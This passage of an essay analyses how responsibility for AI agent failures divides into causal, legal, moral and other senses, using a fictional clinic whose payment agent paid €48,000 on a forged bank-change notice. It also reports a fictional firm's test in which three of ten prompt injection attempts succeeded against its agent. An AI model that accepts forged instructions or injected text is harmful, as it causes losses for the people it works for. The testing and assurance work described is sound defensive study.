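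A claim also has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks and tools, the operating conditions, who has authority, and the acceptable risk. It also warns against combining evidence that could fail for the same reason. The clinic's test results and its log might both come from the vendor's software, so one bug could make both look fine. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a method in which evidence from one deployment doesn't count for another, so the vendor couldn't reuse tests from a clinic with different settings.

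Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument for it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review assurance cases and instructs them to number each defeater, describe it and name the part of the case it challenges. The clinic could use the same format, with entries such as "D3: the vendor has released version 9; defeats the claim that the tested version is running". But the instructions let the model skip the search for defeaters if the case seems to have no issues. The clinic's case would have seemed to have none on the morning of the update, so the model could have skipped the search.

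### One claim for each sense

The table's claims for the clinic are more useful than a company's announcement that "we take full responsibility for our AI agents", which an auditor could not test. The causal claim is about the lost €48,000, and the others are about running the agent from now on.

| Sense | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Without the vendor's update, the agent would not have paid the €48,000 | Reruns from the same saved state, with the check on and off | The agent also pays with the check on, or an unchanged rerun doesn't match the original |
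| Institutional answerability | The finance director answers to the auditor for the agent, and she or her deputy can stop it within ten minutes whenever it is running | Signed acceptances, a rota, timed tests without warning | A Sunday test in which neither of them can stop it |
| Legal answerability | The vendor has promised that the agent will never pay into a changed account without a check, and its insurance covers up to €250,000 for a breach | The contract, the company register, the insurance policy | A lower cap on damages, an exclusion in the policy, the vendor's dissolution |
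| Capacity-responsibility | Nothing in this case depends on the agent's ability to answer for what it does | A review of each step in the argument | A step that relies only on the agent's own explanation |
| Moral responsibility | For every change to the check or the threshold, the records show who decided, what they knew and what else they could have done | Notes from the time of the decision, compared with e-mails | Notes that someone wrote after a loss, or a warning that nobody recorded |
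| Historical responsibility: formation | The vendor's instruction not to trouble staff makes the agent more likely to accept a forged notice | Reruns with and without the instruction | No clear difference between the two |
| Historical responsibility: past contributions | The vendor has promised to sell its software only to a buyer that agrees to repair faults from earlier releases | The contract, and the sale documents if there is a sale | A sale without that condition |

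The clinic can secure the institutional and legal claims before it deploys the agent. It needs to show that an answerable party exists, that people can reach it, and that it can act. The clinic can look the vendor up in the company register, ring the deputy on a Sunday, and time how long it takes to stop the agent. The capacity claim and the promise about a future sale don't depend on an incident either, and the clinic can use invented notices to test the effect of the vendor's instruction.

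Nobody can establish the cause of a loss before it happens, but the clinic can check in advance that it would be able to investigate one. Once a month, it could pick an old payment, restore the agent to the point before it paid, and see whether an unchanged rerun matches the original. If the developer has withdrawn the model or a saved state is incomplete, the clinic would find out before it needed the evidence. Liability also can't be settled until there is an actual loss and, if the parties disagree, a court has ruled.

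The moral claim in the table is only about records. An assurance framework should preserve the evidence needed to judge blame, but it shouldn't include a verdict. The people who write the assurance case often work for the clinic or the vendor, so they would be judging their own colleagues. Employees would also have good reason to stop writing candid notes if the same document would later include a verdict on their guilt.

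### Four faulty inferences

Keeping these claims apart takes some effort because people tend to judge cause and blame together. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment about a human user and an AI system that hack bank accounts for money. In the versions with an intermediate level of agency, participants rated whichever of the two did the hacking higher on causality, blame and foreseeability. This needn't be an error, since the same facts can bear on all three, but people can easily mistake a finding under one sense for a finding under another.

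**From a complete log to blame.** A log may not even be complete in the way that matters. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested how often simple rules wrongly accept an agent's records as sufficient. The benchmark has 64 artificial cases and eight kinds of question:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what operation the agent requested or carried out
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
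- which data and tools it touched
- which versions were running
- how far anyone can verify the answers

A rule that accepted any record with a trace of the decision was wrong in 75% of cases. A rule that looked for a ledger entry, such as a signed record, was wrong in 50%. Solozobov deliberately removed or scrambled evidence in most cases, so these figures show that the existence of a log proves little, but not how often real logs fall short. The clinic's log wouldn't show who acted, because it names only a shared account.

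Investigators could answer all eight questions from a log and still not know who deserves blame. Two vendors could have identical logs even though at one, an engineer told the manager over lunch that the update would disable the check, and the manager released it anyway. At the other, nobody had reason to suspect a problem, so only the first manager clearly deserves blame.

An investigator who finds a name in the "owner" field may start looking for what that person did wrong. At the clinic this would waste time, since the payment would have gone through whether or not the owner was at work. Porter and colleagues warn that finding the person with the relevant duty doesn't settle liability or blame, and it doesn't settle causation either. One precaution is to write down what happened before looking up who owned the agent. If the owner did contribute, for example by ignoring the update notes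 before going on leave, the dates and e-mails should show it.

**From a cause to liability.** If a different model would have refused to pay, the developer's model was a cause of the payment in the same sense as the vendor's update. The clinic still has only a weak claim against the developer, because a claimant in negligence has to prove more than causation.

*No Such Thing as Accident* disputes the separation of causal and moral questions, arguing that to find someone causally responsible is already to find them morally responsible, even without fault in the traditional sense. This is partly right, because investigators do make value judgements when they choose which causes to report. For example, they would leave out the clinic's electricity supply, although it was also necessary for the payment. But responsibility without fault may be only a duty to explain, and it doesn't establish that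 the law provides a remedy.

Someone may have to answer for a harm even when nobody is to blame. One example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener uses the case to set up a paradox of three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true, and resolves it by arguing that a person can be answerable without being at fault.

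Baum and colleagues also explain who is entitled to an answer. In another version of their case about the research leader, the leader's agent keeps declining meetings, and a student gradually loses her supervision. The student has the power to oblige the leader to respond. The leader can offer a justification, an excuse or a denial, or reply that the harm fell outside her role. If none of these applies, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise. An assurance case should therefore name the people who can demand an answer as well as the person who has to give one.

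### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a mathematical argument that accountability becomes impossible once AI agents are autonomous enough. They imagine dividing responsibility for each type of outcome among the humans and AI agents involved, and lay down four axioms for a legitimate division:

1. **Attributability:** anyone with a share of responsibility must have had a causal effect on the outcome.
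2. **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The axioms conflict only if humans and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each influences the next and the last influences the first, and the agents in the loop are autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. The threshold, which they call the Accountability Horizon, is *a* = 1 − 1/*n*.

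They also assume that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what the human wants and what the agent decides for itself, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that a member has some foresight of an outcome if and only if it has some effect on it.

The proof starts from the fact that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By the first axiom, only those members can have a share. Part of what each AI agent does is hidden from the others, so no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, no share can exceed that figure. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is above the threshold, and this contradicts the fourth axiom.

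For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each can have a share of at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The theorem applies to fewer systems than the paper's introduction suggests. Tibebu and Shemtaga open with AI agents that reallocate a hospital's ventilators, and say that existing frameworks can't satisfactorily settle who is accountable when a patient dies. But in their simplified model of this case, *a* is 0.175, far below the threshold. Their model of a trading firm is also below it, at 0.621, until they increase the agents' autonomy. They checked the threshold on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but they calculated the unallocated share from the same formula. The check therefore confirms the algebra and not the model's fit to real systems, as they acknowledge.

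The second step of the proof has a gap. The others in the loop may be able to foresee an outcome because they know how common it is, even if they know little about how an independent agent will decide. Suppose an agent decides entirely for itself, so that *a* is close to 1, and pays on 90% of forged notices. Its supervisor can't see how it decides but can still predict, with 90% confidence, that a forged notice will lead to a payment. According to the theorem, the supervisor's foresight should be close to zero. A related formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the main bound doesn't. At best, the argument works for outcomes that are unlikely to begin with.

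A system below the threshold isn't necessarily acceptable either, because the axioms allow AI agents to have shares of responsibility. The loop in the hospital model contains two AI models and one physician, whose share can be at most 82.5%. At least 17.5% therefore goes to software, which can't answer to the patient's family or to a court.

Suppose the hospital assigns answerability by role, and its medical director must answer for everything the loop does. The director can be answerable for an outcome without having contributed to it or foreseen it, so the first two axioms don't apply. The other two are satisfied because one person answers in full for every outcome. The axioms therefore no longer conflict, however autonomous the agents are.

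Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that a hospital could satisfy the last two axioms by naming one human overseer, but they count this as sacrificing the first two. That would be a serious sacrifice if the hospital wanted to blame the overseer, who may have caused and foreseen nothing, but it gives up nothing if it wants someone who must find out what happened and explain it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also find that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if the first axiom requires only that the group as a whole had an effect.

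Completeness is also a strange requirement for answerability. Baum and colleagues write that responsibility "is not a pie", so a principal and a software provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability as an example of a law that leaves no part of a harm unallocated. But under that rule each defendant can owe the whole amount, so their shares would add up to more than 1. Blame needn't add up to 1 either, since sometimes nobody deserves any.

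Even if the gap were repaired, the theorem would cover only the division of a fixed total among individuals according to what each contributed and could foresee. Two insurers might agree to split a loss this way and would need a rule for any part left over. The theorem doesn't rule out someone answering for a highly autonomous system.

A medical director who can neither see what the agents do nor stop them would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures outside the director's control, even if the appointment satisfied an axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audits and transparency can't restore accountability unless they also make the agents less autonomous. That may be true of their shares of responsibility, but the director needs records and a working off switch to give a useful answer. Filling the role before anything goes wrong also helps. Burgess expects that in a system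 of many AI agents a chain of responsibility may have no unique end, and investigators could spend months looking for one.

### An "accountable claim" about Copilot

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a framework for checking AI agents continuously instead of once a year. It starts from an "accountable claim", a claim about the system that management is willing to stand behind. The auditor breaks the claim down into objectives and risks, and links each risk to pass-or-fail tests. The framework then combines the results into a weighted score, which it compares with a threshold at each level. The final result is a status such as green, amber or red.

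In this framework, calling a system "accountable" is a claim about how it performs. It doesn't establish who must explain a failure, to whom, or with what powers.

A fictional firm, FairOrg, has 2,000 staff and is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot and its own agent, PolicyHelper. Its board claims that the two "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". Data protection scores 0.85 and passes its threshold of 0.80. Resistance to attack scores 0.77 and fails, largely because 3 of 10 attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads) succeeded. With data protection weighted at 60% and resistance to attack at 40%, the total is 81.8%, just above the board's threshold of 80%, and the result is "Green with Exceptions".

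The claim was that the system has both properties, and the tests showed that it lacked one. An average is a poor way to test such a claim. If data protection had scored a perfect 1.0 and the other results had stayed the same, the overall claim would have passed even with 84% of the injection attempts succeeding. Lupo and colleagues recognise that averaging can hide failures, and their framework records the exception and requires someone to fix it. But the example doesn't name that person or give a deadline.

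FairOrg should first split the claim in two, so that each half can fail by itself. It could then add claims about responsibility:

- **Institutional answerability:** the head of security has agreed to explain every failed test to the board within five working days, and can withdraw PolicyHelper on the same day.
- **Legal answerability:** FairOrg's contracts make it answerable to its clients if PolicyHelper reveals their files.
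- **Causal responsibility:** if a file leaks, FairOrg can rerun the conversation without the injected text and see whether PolicyHelper still reveals the file.
- **Capacity-responsibility:** no finding relies only on PolicyHelper's account of its own behaviour.
- **Moral responsibility:** the records show who kept PolicyHelper running after the failed test, what they knew about it, and why they did so.
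- **Historical responsibility, formation:** FairOrg has kept every version of its instructions to PolicyHelper and can test whether any of them made injection easier.
- **Historical responsibility, past contributions:** the departments that left older files without confidentiality labels will label them by a fixed date.

The last claim addresses a weakness in the example, where the test for file labels scored only 0.78 because of older files. The claim about moral responsibility changes what the green status means. If a client's file later leaks through prompt injection, "Green with Exceptions" will be evidence that the board received a report of the weakness and accepted it.

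### Objections to keeping the senses apart

One worry is that this separation could let a company accept a duty to answer, publish a well-written statement, and treat blame and compensation as matters for someone else. OpenAI, for example, has so far faced few consequences for the Medicare breach. Baum and colleagues share the worry, and cite work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person didn't really control.

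An answer is of little use if nobody can test it, but combining answerability with blame would probably make matters worse. If agreeing to answer meant admitting fault, company lawyers would advise silence, and victims would lose the information they need to prove fault. Making the duty to answer more demanding would be better. The clinic's contract could give the vendor ten days to explain an incident, require it to hand over its test records, and let the auditor ask further questions. It could also state that an explanation doesn't settle any claim for damages, and the presumption of blame remains if the explanation is poor.

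Lawyers might object that the law already combines the senses. Negligence requires both causation and a lack of reasonable care. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) calls it a canonical principle that the criminal law may punish people only if they are to blame, and that they are to blame only if they were at fault. On this view, courts combine cause, fault and liability for good reason, and a framework should not separate them.

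A court's findings about cause and carelessness are good evidence for the corresponding causal and moral claims. But a judge in a negligence case has to decide duty, breach and causation separately, and the claim fails if any one of them is missing, so the result alone may be little evidence about the others. The clinic's claim against the developer could fail because the loss is purely economic, even if the developer was careless. A framework that recorded this result as "developer not at fault" would be wrong. Under the reasonable-person standard, a court can also find someone negligent who did their best. Many disputes settle without any findings.

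The objection about workload is harder to answer. A clinic with a dozen agents would struggle to make seven claims for each one, and people who have to fill in too many forms stop reading them. An agent that sorts newsletters probably needs only an owner and an off switch. The full set makes sense for agents that can move large sums, injure someone or reveal private records.

One record can also support several claims, so supporting them all takes less work than their number suggests. A version history, for example, is evidence about causation, breach of contract and the origins of a disposition. A corrupted history would weaken all three claims, so the clinic should keep a copy where the vendor can't change it.

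Distinguishing the senses of responsibility can also save work. Baum and colleagues trace inadequate instructions to the principal and a failure to follow adequate ones to the software's provider, so an investigator who finds the fault also learns whom to question first. An auditor who only wants to know whether somebody can stop the agent now doesn't have to wait for a hundred reruns.

### The clinic case under every sense

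These findings concern the original €48,000. They assume that English law applies and that the agent read both notices before it changed the bank details.

| Sense | Finding | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The fraudster's decision, both copies of the notice and the vendor's update were causes. The owner's leave was not. | Whether a reviewer would have caught the forgery, which decides whether the €50,000 threshold was a cause |
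| Role-responsibility and institutional answerability | The clinic must answer to its auditor. Whoever set the threshold should explain first, and the owner must explain the arrangements for cover. | Whether the owner had accepted real duties and could stop the agent; whether there was a deputy |
| Legal answerability and liability | The clinic still owes its supplier. Its best realistic claim is against the vendor in contract, and its claim against the developer is weak. Nobody can sue the agent. | What the vendor promised, any cap on damages, and whether the clinic's own carelessness reduces them |
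| Capacity-responsibility | The case gives no reason to doubt the capacity of the people involved. There is no accepted evidence that the agent has the capacity to be responsible. | What evidence would show that an AI agent had it |
| Moral responsibility | The fraudster is to blame. The case for blaming the owner is weak. | What the vendor's staff and the clinic's managers knew, and what careful people in their jobs would have done |
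| Historical responsibility: formation | The agent's readiness to believe forged notices came from the developer's training, the vendor's design or both. The update removed a safeguard but did not create this tendency. | How much came from each, and whether anyone should have foreseen it |
| Historical responsibility: past contributions | The vendor has the strongest reasons to restore the check, because its update removed it and it can easily put it back. | Who would bear the loss if the vendor dissolved or had no money |
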